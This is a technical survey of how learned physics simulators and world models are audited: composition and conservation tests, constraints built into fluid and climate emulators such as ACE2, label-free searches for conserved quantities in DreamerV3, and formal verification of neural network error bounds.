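A simulator with a fixed time step passes the composition test automatically, because taking eight steps is the same calculation as taking three and then five. Shikhman confirmed this with networks that repeated one fixed step eight times. Their composition error was exactly zero, while their errors against the true state ranged from 0.13% to 0.56%. A pass would therefore be uninformative for most of the simulators discussed so far.

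### Which test catches which defect

Shikhman planted defects in otherwise exact simulators to find out what the tests can detect. The easiest case to follow is heat spreading around a ring. The balance test adds up the heat, and the energy test uses the sum of the squared temperatures, which can only fall as the ring evens out. A *scaling* test checks that doubling every starting temperature doubles every later one. A *response* test adds a small ripple to the starting state and checks that it fades at the right rate. The table gives the outcome that the heat equation implies for each of five defects.

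| Defect | Composition | Balance | Energy | Scaling | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Spreads heat twice as fast | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Adds heat evenly everywhere | Passes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Passes |
| Runs on an uneven clock | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Blurs every output once | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |

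The frozen simulator, which returns its input unchanged, passes four of the five tests because running it twice gives the same result as running it once, and it creates no heat. It fails PDECheck's response test. The true ripple shrank to 84% of its height after a time of 0.05 and to 49% after 0.2, but the frozen simulator left it at full height, which gave errors of 19% and 104%.

Excess diffusion passes the same four tests for a different reason. A simulator that spreads heat twice as fast as it should behaves like a ring made of a better conductor, which obeys every law that all such rings share. Only a test that uses the correct rate of spreading can detect the error. The response test does this by comparing the simulator with a trusted solution, which the other four tests don't need.

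The added source shows the opposite pattern, since the balance test catches it immediately and the response test misses it. In PDECheck's example, the source raises every temperature by 0.4 per unit of time, so a ring with an average temperature of 1 gains 8% in heat by time 0.2. The response test misses this gain because it uses the difference between the runs with and without the ripple, and the source adds the same amount to both.

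The composition test can detect errors that a comparison at a single time misses. Shikhman took trained networks that simulated heat flow and multiplied their time input by a constant factor in one version and by a factor that varied with the requested time in another. At one chosen time, the two versions gave identical predictions, each with a state error of 1.01%, so a comparison at that time alone could not have separated them. The composition error was 0.047% with the constant factor and 0.513% with the varying one. The constant-factor version was also wrong, but it passed the composition test because time intervals scaled by the same factor still add up consistently.

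PDECheck also compares the average rates of change implied by a short step and a longer one. This score is hard to interpret because the average rate changes as heat spreads, so even a perfect simulator scores above zero, while one that predicts no change scores exactly zero. Shikhman therefore leaves the score out of rankings.

### Trained networks and the composition penalty

If composition errors signal trouble, training a network to reduce them might help. Shikhman tested this on three one-dimensional equations: heat flow, *advection* (a pattern carried along at constant speed) and Burgers' equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid. All the networks were Fourier neural operators, which process a field partly by splitting it into waves. After a shared first stage, each network continued training in three versions, one on the data alone, one with a penalty on composition error, and one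 with a penalty for violating the equation. Each equation had five training runs.

Advection gave the fairest comparison, because in all five runs the composition-trained network could be matched with a data-only network of similar validation accuracy. The composition error was lower with the penalty, at 0.156% compared with 0.231% for the data-only networks, a ratio of 1.48 (95% interval 1.34 to 1.62). However, the penalty raised the state error on test data from 0.227% to 0.260%. In rollouts to four times the longest training interval, the error was 1.025% with the penalty and 0.890% without it.

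Penalising violations of the equation worked better. It reduced the state error on all three equations and cut the long-rollout error for advection to 0.511%, but the long-rollout error for Burgers' equation rose from 0.155% to 0.254%. The designer must also know the equation to use this penalty.

*Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators* (Shikhman, 2026), an earlier study of heat flow and Burgers' equation, found a rank correlation of 0.635 between the composition error on a trajectory and the error of the rollout. That figure pools two equations, two architectures and two training methods. Within the eight combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 on test data similar to the training data.

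In the later experiments with PDECheck, the correlation was 0.092 for heat, 0.458 for advection and 0.063 for Burgers' equation, but 0.840 when all three were pooled. An equation that is hard to learn tends to produce large errors of both kinds, which creates a strong correlation across equations even if composition error is a poor guide to which of two networks for the same equation is better. An auditor choosing between two such networks should give the 0.635 little weight.

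### What a failure and a pass establish

A failed test shows that a prediction violates the law if the law applies and the auditor can measure the violation accurately enough. Either condition can fail. For example, water in a closed basin doesn't conserve momentum, because waves bounce off the walls, so even a perfect simulator would fail a momentum test.

Measurement error also affects these audits. Shikhman checked the mass balance of simulated gas in three dimensions, both for the whole periodic grid and for one eighth of it. The whole-grid check needs no estimate of boundary flow, and it gave an error of 0.01% for the reference data and 0.36% for one network. For the smaller region, the auditor has to estimate the flow across the boundary from stored snapshots, and the reference data had an error of 0.31%, close to the network's 0.37%. Auditors therefore have to set the acceptable error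 by running the same test on trusted data.

A pass shows only that the prediction obeyed the law for the states and durations tested. A simulator can still pass after a change that makes its predictions worse. When Shikhman blurred the outputs of the gas networks, the balance error for the whole grid stayed the same, because blurring moves mass between cells without changing the total. The energy error barely changed either, because almost all the energy was heat, whose total the blur also preserved. In simulations of a magnetised fluid, blurring reduced the divergence of the magnetic field, which should be zero, from 0.26 to 0.08, but raised the state error from 28% to 43%.

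### Building conservation and symmetry into fluid simulators

If a simulator keeps failing a test of a physical law, its designer can build that law into the network. In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, Huang and Greenberg (2025) compared networks with built-in conservation laws, symmetries, or both, keeping the number of weights similar. The networks simulated shallow water in a closed basin and turbulence in a two-dimensional incompressible fluid.

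To conserve the mass of the shallow water, the program takes the network's predicted change in surface height and subtracts the average change over the whole basin. For the turbulent fluid, the network outputs a number at every cell corner, and the flow through each side of a cell is the difference between the numbers at that side's two ends. Around a cell, each corner's number is added once and subtracted once, so the total outflow is zero whatever the network outputs. This construction also conserves momentum on the periodic grid. The symmetries were quarter turns and reflections of the square grid.

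The table gives the normalised errors in water height and fluid velocity. "Diverged" means that at least one rollout went to infinity.

| Built in | Water, 1 hour | Water, 25 hours | Turbulence, 36 s | Turbulence, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | Diverged | 1.56 | 3.32 |
| Conservation laws | 0.10 | Diverged | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| Turns and reflections | 0.045 | Diverged | 1.37 | 1.42 |
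| Both | 0.032 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

On shallow water, only the network with both kinds of constraint was still accurate after 25 hours. Conserving mass didn't prevent the others from diverging because it fixes only the average height, so peaks and troughs can grow without limit as long as they cancel. A network that conserved mass and respected symmetry under quarter turns, but not reflections, stayed finite for 25 hours, but its error was 1,743.

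Huang and Greenberg conclude that symmetries help more than conservation laws and that combining the two works best. Their results mostly support this, but when they repeated the turbulence test with another architecture, the network that conserved only momentum had the lowest error at 36 seconds, 1.24 compared with 1.29 for the fully constrained network. By 60 seconds, the fully constrained network had the lower error. The symmetric networks also took about four times as long to train.

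The turbulence errors are all above 1, so none of the networks was still tracking individual eddies well. The constrained network reproduced the statistics of the flow better, including how much energy eddies of each size carry. On measured ocean currents, building in both kinds of constraint raised the correlation between the predicted and true eastward current 12 hours ahead from 0.01 to 0.45, but the correlation fell to 0.11 at 120 hours.

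### Mass and water in climate emulators

A climate emulator is a learned simulator of the atmosphere that runs for years or centuries of simulated time. The Ai2 Climate Emulator, or ACE, advances the global atmosphere six hours per step. Its first version had no built-in conservation laws. *ACE* (2023) reports that the emulator's global water budget was usually off by less than 0.1 millimetres of rain per day but sometimes by 0.4, compared with typical rainfall of 3 millimetres per day. The global average surface pressure due to dry air, which should stay constant, was off by up to 150 pascals, or about 0.15%. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), the developers enforced the water and dry-air budgets exactly because they wanted to run simulations for a century.

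Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, describe how the second version does this. After each step, the program corrects the network's output in order:

1. It sets any negative moisture, rainfall or radiation to zero.
2. It shifts the surface pressure by the same amount everywhere, so that the total mass of dry air stays the same.
3. It multiplies rainfall everywhere by one factor, so that global rainfall equals evaporation minus the increase of water in the air.
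4. For the column of air above each grid cell, it sets the water brought in by winds to whatever amount balances the column's budget.

The training loss is computed on the corrected output, so the network learns with the corrections in place. The global corrections do not remove local errors, so dry air can still vanish over Asia if the same amount appears over the Pacific. The column budget always closes because the wind term absorbs any error in the other terms.

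The rainfall correction can also turn an error in one variable into an error in another. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean, and the model reacted far too fast. The water in the air rose by almost 10 millimetres in 90 days. Evaporation rose much less, so the correction balanced the water budget by cutting rainfall, at first by almost 1 millimetre per day, about ten times the drop in physics-based models. The budget balanced perfectly throughout, as it did in the atmosphere model whose corrected rainfall hid the fact that the network was getting worse.

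Even if an atmosphere model closes its budget, a larger model that contains it may not. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) coupled ACE2 to a full ocean model and had to enforce conservation of fresh water separately, because the fresh water arriving from the atmosphere didn't balance the prescribed runoff from rivers.

### What climate emulators leave unconstrained

ACE2 does not conserve energy exactly. Watt-Meyer and colleagues explain that the energy budget has more terms and that the physics-based models used for training also violate energy conservation. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) notes that the version trained on a reconstruction of past weather does not conserve energy exactly either.

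Clark and colleagues added an energy correction to a later version. At the end of each step, it changes the temperature everywhere by the same amount, so that the atmosphere's energy rises by exactly the net heat it receives. They also had to allow for 1.13 watts per square metre of heating that the physics-based training model produces without any physical source, which would warm the whole atmosphere by about 3.5 °C per year if nothing removed it. The correction therefore makes the emulator reproduce the training model's violation of energy conservation.

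The energy correction slowed the emulator's reaction to quadrupled carbon dioxide but didn't make the reaction accurate, and Clark and colleagues call the correction "too crude" for that purpose. It forces the temperature to agree with the predicted heat flows, even if those flows are wrong. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) reports that adding the dry-air and moisture constraints to the original ACE also did not produce the correct fast response to carbon dioxide. One form of the moisture constraint gave a response with the wrong sign.

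The underlying problem was that sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together over the past 80 years, so a network trained on that period can't separate their effects on air temperature. Given a sea surface 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide at its historical level, a version of ACE2 trained on such data predicted that the land would cool, a result that mass and water budgets don't rule out.

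Clark and colleagues fixed the problem by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days while the sea warmed steadily. The new emulator's error in the 4 °C test was only 0.22 °C, and it responded to quadrupled carbon dioxide at the right speed. A version trained on the same data without the energy correction still approximately conserved energy.

Very long runs can still fail with every correction switched on. Clark and colleagues used the new emulator to simulate 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and almost all the water there disappeared within a year. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years. The main cause remains unknown, though further tests suggested that it was neither the energy correction nor the new training data.

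## Looking for conserved quantities when the law is not given

To audit a fluid or climate simulator against a known law, an auditor must be able to compute the law's terms from the prediction. This isn't possible for many world models, because they compress images into an internal, or *latent*, state, and nobody has written the energy as a function of the numbers in that state. An auditor can instead search the data for a function that stays constant over time, then check rollouts against it. Such searches can find the energy of small mechanical systems, but the function is itself learned, which limits what the check can show.

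### Constant along a trajectory, different between trajectories

A useful invariant C keeps its value along any one trajectory and takes different values on different trajectories. The second condition excludes functions such as C = 7, which never change because they ignore the state. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, combines the two conditions in a *variance ratio*:

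ratio(C) = (average variance of C within a trajectory) / (variance of C over all the data).

The ratio is 0 for a perfect invariant and close to 1 for a function that varies as much within a trajectory as across the whole dataset.

To search for a low ratio, choose a list of features of the state, such as squares and products of its components, and let C be a weighted sum of them with weights a. Let W be the average covariance matrix of the features within a trajectory and T their covariance matrix over all the data. The ratio is then aᵀWa / aᵀTa, and the weights that minimise it solve the eigenvalue problem

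Wa = λTa

with the smallest λ, which is itself the ratio. A standard routine finds all the solutions at once, ranked from most to least conserved.

Two trajectories of the spring, the circles q² + p² = 1 and q² + p² = 3, illustrate the search, with q² and p² as the features. Along each circle, q² rises exactly as p² falls. Each feature's variance within a circle, averaged over the two circles, is 0.625, and the covariance averages −0.625. These are the entries of W. Each feature's mean also differs between the circles (0.5 and 1.5), which adds 0.25 to every entry and gives T. With equal weights, Wa is zero, so λ = 0 and the search has found q² + p², which is twice the energy. With weights 1 and −1, λ = 1. For q² alone, the ratio is 0.625/0.875, or about 0.71. If both circles had the same radius, q² + p² would not vary across the data and the search could not find it, so the data must include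 trajectories with different energies.

Current work on finding invariants from trajectories goes back to *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020), although *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a review by Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier search that used symbolic regression. Liu and Tegmark counted dimensions instead of using a variance ratio. Each independent conservation law removes one dimension from the set of states that a trajectory can reach. Their program adds noise to a state, and a trained network pulls the result back towards the trajectory. The directions in which the pulled-back points hardly spread correspond to conserved quantities. The count was right for all five systems they tested, including three orbiting bodies, but it depends on the trajectory. A double pendulum normally has one conserved quantity, its energy, yet on one special periodic orbit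 the count was three, because a closed loop in a four-dimensional space has only one dimension.

### Why the answer is not unique

Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. If E is constant, so are E², sin E and −3E + 5, and the variance ratio is zero for all of them. When a system has several invariants, a search may also mix them. For example, a projectile without air resistance conserves its horizontal velocity and its energy separately, so a search may return either one or some combination.

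An invariant found in a limited region may also fail outside it. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, start from the classical theorem that a smooth system with d state variables has d − 1 independent conserved quantities near any state that is not at rest, whether or not it conserves anything overall. For example, the trajectories of a damped spring spiral in towards rest. Within a small patch away from the rest point, one can give each segment of a trajectory its own number, which stays constant along that segment. But all the trajectories approach the same point, so no continuous function can keep different values on them once the region includes that point. Adriazola and colleagues repeat the search on progressively larger regions and record how many invariants remain.

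Even a strict search can return false positives. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, trained networks on a variance ratio, turned the results into formulas, and accepted a formula only if it fluctuated by less than 1% of its average value. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with friction, one formula fluctuated by only 0.046%, but a second filter rejected it because it was nearly the same on every trajectory and so close to a constant. Adding a large constant to any function makes its fluctuation small relative to its average, so the variance ratio divides by the overall variance instead.

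Failing to find an invariant doesn't show that there is none. Ray reports that the method correctly found no law in five systems, but one of them is a frictionless double pendulum, which conserves energy, so that result should count as a miss.

### Holding a simulator to a learned invariant

Once a search has produced C, a program can use it to correct a rollout. After each step it moves the state z back towards the surface on which C has its starting value C₀:

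z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / ‖∇C‖².

This is a *projection*, and α sets its strength. For the spring, one explicit Euler step of 0.1 from (1, 0) lands at (1, −0.1), where the energy is 0.505 instead of 0.5. With the true energy as C and α = 1, the projection moves the state to (0.9950, −0.0995), which lowers the energy to 0.50001 and the error in the state from 0.005 to 0.0003. Almost all of the remaining error is in the timing, which the projection can't correct.

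*FINDE* (Matsubara and Yaguchi, 2022) learns the invariants and the motion together. One network predicts the rates of change, a second outputs K candidate invariants, and the program removes the part of the predicted rates that would change any of the candidates. Matsubara and Yaguchi tested this on a double pendulum in Cartesian coordinates, which has five invariants: the energy, the two rod lengths, and two constraints on the velocities that follow from the rod lengths. Without candidate invariants, predictions stayed accurate for 11% of the test run. With K = 5 this rose to 59%, and with K = 6 the method failed completely, presumably because the sixth candidate held fixed a quantity that should change.

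In a test on two orbiting bodies, adding two learned invariants to a Hamiltonian network kept its predictions accurate for longer, although the one-step error rose by half. In most runs, the learned invariants were the two components of total momentum, up to scale and offset.

### A search that missed the energy

*Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network could find the energy of a projectile, a pendulum and a spring from trajectories alone. The training loss penalised changes in the network's output from one time step to the next, and outputs that varied too little between trajectories. Another version added weak energy labels, which pushed the output at each trajectory's starting state to match the true energy up to scale and offset.

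They also trained a *diffusion model* as a simulator. It generates each change of state by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The table gives the squared correlation (R²) between the learned scalar and the true energy, followed by the standard deviation of the true energy along the simulator's rollouts and along the reference trajectories.

| System | R², no labels | R², weak labels | Energy fluctuation, simulator | Energy fluctuation, reference | Ratio |
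|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.711 | 0.997 | 0.11 | 0.000015 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.0006 | 0.997 | 0.023 | 0.00000063 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.025 | 0.0000011 | 23,000 |

Without labels, the learned scalar was almost uncorrelated with energy on the pendulum and the spring. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that many scalars are conserved and that labels are needed to pick out the energy. This explains the projectile well, since it has other invariants, but it is less convincing for the pendulum and the spring, where every continuous invariant is a function of the energy. A conserved scalar could be uncorrelated with energy there only if it were something like the squared distance of the energy from its average, which rises on both sides of the average. Alternatively, the network's output may not have been conserved. Bukowski and colleagues don't report how constant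 it was.

The labels are also stronger than "weak" suggests, because they give the energy of every starting state. For the pendulum, those states cover a wide range of angles and speeds, so a network could probably learn the energy from the labels alone.

The simulator's rollouts were accurate, with mean squared errors between 0.0003 and 0.006, yet their energy fluctuated thousands of times more than the reference energy. These ratios depend more on the reference than on the simulator. The projectile and spring references come from exact formulas, and the pendulum reference from a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻¹², so their true energy fluctuation should be practically zero. The tiny reference values in the table look like rounding error from 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the same simulator would have had far larger ratios.

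The absolute size of the fluctuation is more informative. For the pendulum, the starting angles and speeds imply energies between −9.8 and 4.5. A fluctuation of 0.023 is 0.16% of that range, or about 0.7% of the typical difference in energy between trajectories. That is small, but each run lasts only one second, about half a swing, and the error could build up over a longer run.

The true energy fluctuated even though the program projected each step towards the starting value of a learned energy. Bukowski and colleagues attribute this to the softness of the correction, but an imperfect learned energy could also account for it. The learned energy's R² with the true energy was at least 0.9999, which allows an error of up to 1% of the spread in energy (the square root of 1 − 0.9999). A rollout that held the learned energy exactly constant could therefore still show a fluctuation in true energy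 of the size they measured.

### An energy-like quantity inside DreamerV3

Bao looked for an invariant inside DreamerV3, a widely used world model that encodes video into a latent state and predicts how that state changes. Bao trained three copies on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, with no physical labels, and then froze their weights. The search used 1,819 features, which were the latent state's coordinates along the 12 directions in which it varied most and all products of up to four of those coordinates.

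Bao added a second criterion, based on Hamilton's equations, to choose among the eight most conserved solutions. The model's one-step change in z should equal B∇C, where B is a fixed antisymmetric matrix. This separates E from E², because the gradient of E² is 2E times the gradient of E, and no single B can fit both. The criterion mainly made the results more consistent. The average correlation with energy was about 0.97 with it and 0.950 without it.

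The recovered scalars correlated with energy at 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975. The correlations could not reach 1 because the pendulum program uses a symplectic integrator with a fairly long step, which makes the textbook energy oscillate by about 12% along the trajectories.

A high correlation does not by itself show that the model learned physics. In six untrained copies with random weights, the same search found scalars with correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. A random network can preserve information about the pendulum's angle and speed, and energy is essentially the only function of these that stays constant, so a search for a constant quantity tends to find energy. The trained models differ mainly in how consistently the search finds it.

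Damped pendulums gave a better control. Bao trained three more models on videos of a pendulum that lost 17% of its energy per swing. This system has no continuous invariant, since every trajectory ends at the same state of rest. The best scalar had a correlation of at most 0.09 with energy, and 20–27% of its variance was within trajectories, compared with about 0.01% in the frictionless models. On trajectories not used in fitting, the variance ratio of the most conserved candidate was 0.98–0.99 with damping and 0.003–0.012 without. So the search does not produce an invariant from every pendulum video.

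The scalar C stayed nearly constant while the model received real frames, but it drifted when the model predicted 50 steps without them. Projecting the latent state back towards the starting value of C reduced the error in the predicted images by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. The same procedure increased the error by 0.5% in the damped models.

For comparison, Bao projected onto 20 random polynomials in each of the three frictionless models. This increased the error by a median of 54%. In two models, no random polynomial did better than the recovered invariant. In the third, 7 of the 20 reduced the error, and 3 did better than the invariant across the range of correction strengths. The best cut the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the invariant. Bao has no explanation for this. The improvement in that model can't be credited specifically to energy conservation.

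The random constraints are also a weak control. A random polynomial normally changes as the pendulum swings, so holding it fixed distorts the motion. A stricter control would hold fixed another quantity that changes only slowly. Bao also fitted C on the same 52 trajectories used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new trajectories might be smaller.

### Why one search succeeded and the other failed

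Bao recovered a pendulum's energy from video without labels, while Bukowski and colleagues failed to recover it even with the angle and speed as inputs. Wang's (2026) result in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* also supports recovery. Wang trained a scalar without energy labels and only afterwards fitted a curve to convert it to energy. For a pendulum, the R² was about 0.98 when the model learned its own coordinates from low-dimensional observations, and 0.88–0.96 when it learned from images. Scalars unrelated to energy gave negative R² values in the same test.

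The training objective probably explains much of the disagreement. Bukowski and colleagues penalised changes between neighbouring time steps, which are only 0.005 seconds apart. In their spring system, the mass's position is not conserved, but its average squared change per step is only 0.00025 of its variance. A network that output the position would therefore have a very low loss, and by symmetry its correlation with energy should be close to zero, as they observed. Over a whole run, the position's variance ratio is about 0.6, so Bao's criterion would reject it. Slow feature analysis, an older method that *How slow is slow?* (2009) describes, is also based on penalising rapid change. It is designed to find signals that vary slowly, which need not be constant.

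Wang's experiments support this explanation. Removing the loss term that compared the scalar at more widely separated times in real trajectories reduced the R² on images to 0.49, and removing the term that keeps the scalar from becoming a constant reduced it to 0.25. Bao's eigenvalue method also finds the best combination of features directly, whereas gradient training can stop at a poor one. Bukowski and colleagues saw this in a simpler model built from fixed features. Even with labels, a short training run on the pendulum found mostly the kinetic energy (R² = 0.78), while a longer run with more data reached 0.9998. They ran each condition only once.

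So a label-free search can find a pendulum's energy, and the failure was due more to one loss function than to a general limit. But a pendulum is an easy case because it has only one independent invariant. In a system with several, the search would return mixtures of them, and an auditor without labels could not tell which mixture was the energy.

### What a learned yardstick can show

A large drift in C can reveal a fault even if nobody knows what C means physically. If C stays within a narrow band along real trajectories not used to fit it, but moves far outside that band in a rollout from a similar starting state, the rollout is not behaving like the real system. In Bao's frictionless models, the variance ratios on new trajectories correspond to fluctuations of 5–11% of the overall spread in C, so only drifts well above that level would count as evidence.

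Converting such a drift into units of energy is much less reliable. A correlation of 0.97 leaves an error of about 24% of the spread in energy, though the oscillation of the textbook energy accounts for some of that error.

A steady C is weaker evidence, because the rollout may be conserving the wrong quantity, as the symplectic model did in the three-body test by Wang and colleagues. Wang calls a learned invariant "a witness, not a certificate" unless someone has shown how closely it follows the true energy. Also, if the encoder leaves a small moving object out of the latent state, no function of that state can account for the object's energy. And if the simulator already projects its states onto C, a constant C does not test the network's own predictions, just as a corrected water budget did not test the uncorrected rainfall.

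The check also applies only to conditions like those in the data. Bao's pendulum had no motor and did not interact with other objects. A robot's motors add energy, so a correct world model should show the robot's energy changing, and an auditor would have to compare that change with the work done by the motors. A planner may also choose actions that lead to states unlike any in the data, where the real system may no longer conserve C.

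An auditor who can measure the true energy of some real states can calibrate C and estimate its error. If the formula for the energy is known, Wang's approach does not need C. It decodes the latent state into positions and velocities and computes the energy from those. The decoder introduces its own error, but the auditor can measure it by comparing decoded states with real ones.

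## Proving error bounds for a particular trained network

*Neural network verification* uses a program to prove that a trained network, with its weights fixed, satisfies an inequality for every input in a region. Testing can't give this certainty, even on a million states, because it leaves the states in between unchecked. The drift bounds for Hamiltonian networks need such a proof because they assume that the learned energy's gradient is within ε of the true energy's gradient throughout a region.

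Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, show how badly sampling can mislead. They took a published network that models how a contaminant spreads through groundwater and measured its *residual*, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the governing equation. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million. Their verifier proved that the squared residual is at most 21.34 anywhere.

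Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define the task mathematically. A network that simulates a known physical law is easier to check in this respect, because the law defines the right answer.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Take a network with two hidden neurons that is meant to output the spring's force, −q:

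N(q) = 1.01·ReLU(−q) − 0.99·ReLU(q),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Its error, N(q) + q, works out as 0.01|q|, so it never exceeds 0.01 for q between −1 and 1. For a large network no such formula is available, and a verifier has to derive a bound from the weights. *Interval bound propagation* does this by replacing each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it:

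1. The input q lies in [−1, 1], and so does −q.
2. Both ReLU outputs therefore lie in [0, 1].
3. Multiplying by the output weights gives [0, 1.01] and [−0.99, 0], so N(q) lies in [−0.99, 1.01].
4. Adding q gives a range of [−1.99, 2.01] for the error.

The result is correct but about 200 times too wide. The method treats the terms as independent, so it allows q = 1 and ReLU(−q) = 1 at the same time, even though ReLU(−q) = 1 requires q = −1.

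Cutting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound. With 200 pieces of width 0.01, the same arithmetic proves that the error is at most 0.02. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At that resolution, two inputs need 40,000 pieces and six need 64 trillion.

### Tighter bounds and their cost

*Linear relaxation* encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Because the lines depend on q, terms in q can cancel. With α = ½ they cancel completely in the example, and the error range shrinks to [−0.495, 0.505]. Splitting the range of q once, at q = 0, makes each ReLU a straight line on each half, and the method then finds the exact bound of 0.01, which is tighter than the bound intervals gave with 200 pieces.

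*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading program of this type. The program starts from the output and substitutes linear bounds layer by layer until only the inputs remain, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. It tunes each α, splits any region where the bound is inconclusive, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It can also bound a network's derivatives, which a certificate for a learned energy would require. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

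In a deep network, the slack from each layer's lines accumulates, so the verifier needs more pieces. Each piece also takes longer to process. Eiras and colleagues compared three methods on one network, allowing each 10,000 seconds to bound the squared residual. With intervals, they processed 5 million pieces but proved a bound of only 2,780. With full backward substitution, they processed 19,000 pieces and proved a bound of 178. Their own method, ∂-CROWN, substitutes backwards for only part of the calculation. With it, they processed 130,000 pieces and proved a bound of 13.

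### Certified residuals

Eiras and colleagues certified *physics-informed* networks, which are trained with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. Each network takes a time and a position along a line and outputs the solution at that point. The table lists the squared residuals and the time ∂-CROWN took on a laptop.

| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest in a million samples | Certified bound | Time |
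|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

Training the Burgers network had taken 13 minutes.

A small residual can still allow a large error in the solution. For the equation du/dt = u, a constant residual of 0.001 produces an error of 22 by time 10. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) derives conditions under which a certified residual limits the solution error, using quantities that a program can compute without knowing the true solution. *Learn and Verify* (2026) also produces machine-verifiable error bounds, and its verification step doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

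These certificates have limited relevance to learned simulators, because each network in the table represents the solution from one starting condition, while a simulator has to be right from every starting state a planner might consider.

### Certified closeness to a known law

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, certify what a simulator needs, namely that a network N(x) stays within ε of a reference law f(x) at every state x in a region. Their program covers the region with boxes and treats each box as follows:

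1. It replaces f with a linear approximation and computes a proven limit on the approximation's error.
2. A network verifier looks for a state where N might differ from f by more than ε, given that limit.
3. If there is no such state, the box is certified. If the verifier finds one, the program compares N with f itself at that state. A real violation is a counterexample, and a false alarm leads the program to cut the box in two.

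One study proved error bounds for networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, covering ten systems with one to seven state variables. The proofs took between 0.35 and 95 seconds on a desktop computer, and the longest was for a spacecraft with seven state variables. An older solver, dReal, failed to finish within an hour on eight of the ten systems.

Such a certificate means the real system behaves like the network plus an unknown disturbance no larger than ε. If an engineer proves the network stays safe under every such disturbance, the real system is safe too, as long as it remains in the region.

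Mathiesen and colleagues also checked a network that predicts 50 steps of a trajectory at once. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but the program found 29 counterexamples with errors above 0.1. The program certified 99.03% of the region, so a user could still rely on the network in that part.

Larger networks take far longer to certify. It took 89 hours to certify that the outputs of a network with 67,000 weights stayed within 0.6 of those of a network with 4.2 million. The larger network, which served as the reference, had learned the chaotic Lorenz system from trajectories. The certificate therefore bounds the difference between the two networks, but it doesn't show that either one follows the Lorenz equations.

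### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barriers

A bound on one step doesn't determine which states a long rollout can reach. A *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains, a system is safe if this set contains no unsafe states. One can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them.

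The simplest method is to enclose the current states in a box, compute a box that must contain all the next states, and repeat. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves that interval propagation gives a valid next box for a learned dynamics network. But the boxes can grow even when the true set doesn't. Suppose the spring starts in a square of half-width 0.01 in phase space. Its exact motion only rotates the square. If a program draws a new upright box around the rotated square every 0.1 units of time, each box is 9.5% wider than the last, and after one swing the half-width is about 3. Bounding several steps together reduces this growth but makes each calculation harder.

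*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies neural ODEs with five state variables, advanced in discrete steps. It proves that deciding whether a trajectory can enter a target region within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case. A verifier can still succeed on particular systems, especially if it can use their structure.

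A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at a rest point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory, so the system must approach the rest point. For a spring with friction, a slightly modified version of the energy is a Lyapunov function. In discrete time, the verifier must prove that, at every state x where V is below a chosen level, V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed positive κ, and that the next state stays inside the box being checked. A *barrier function* h is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. If h never falls faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, it can't cross zero.

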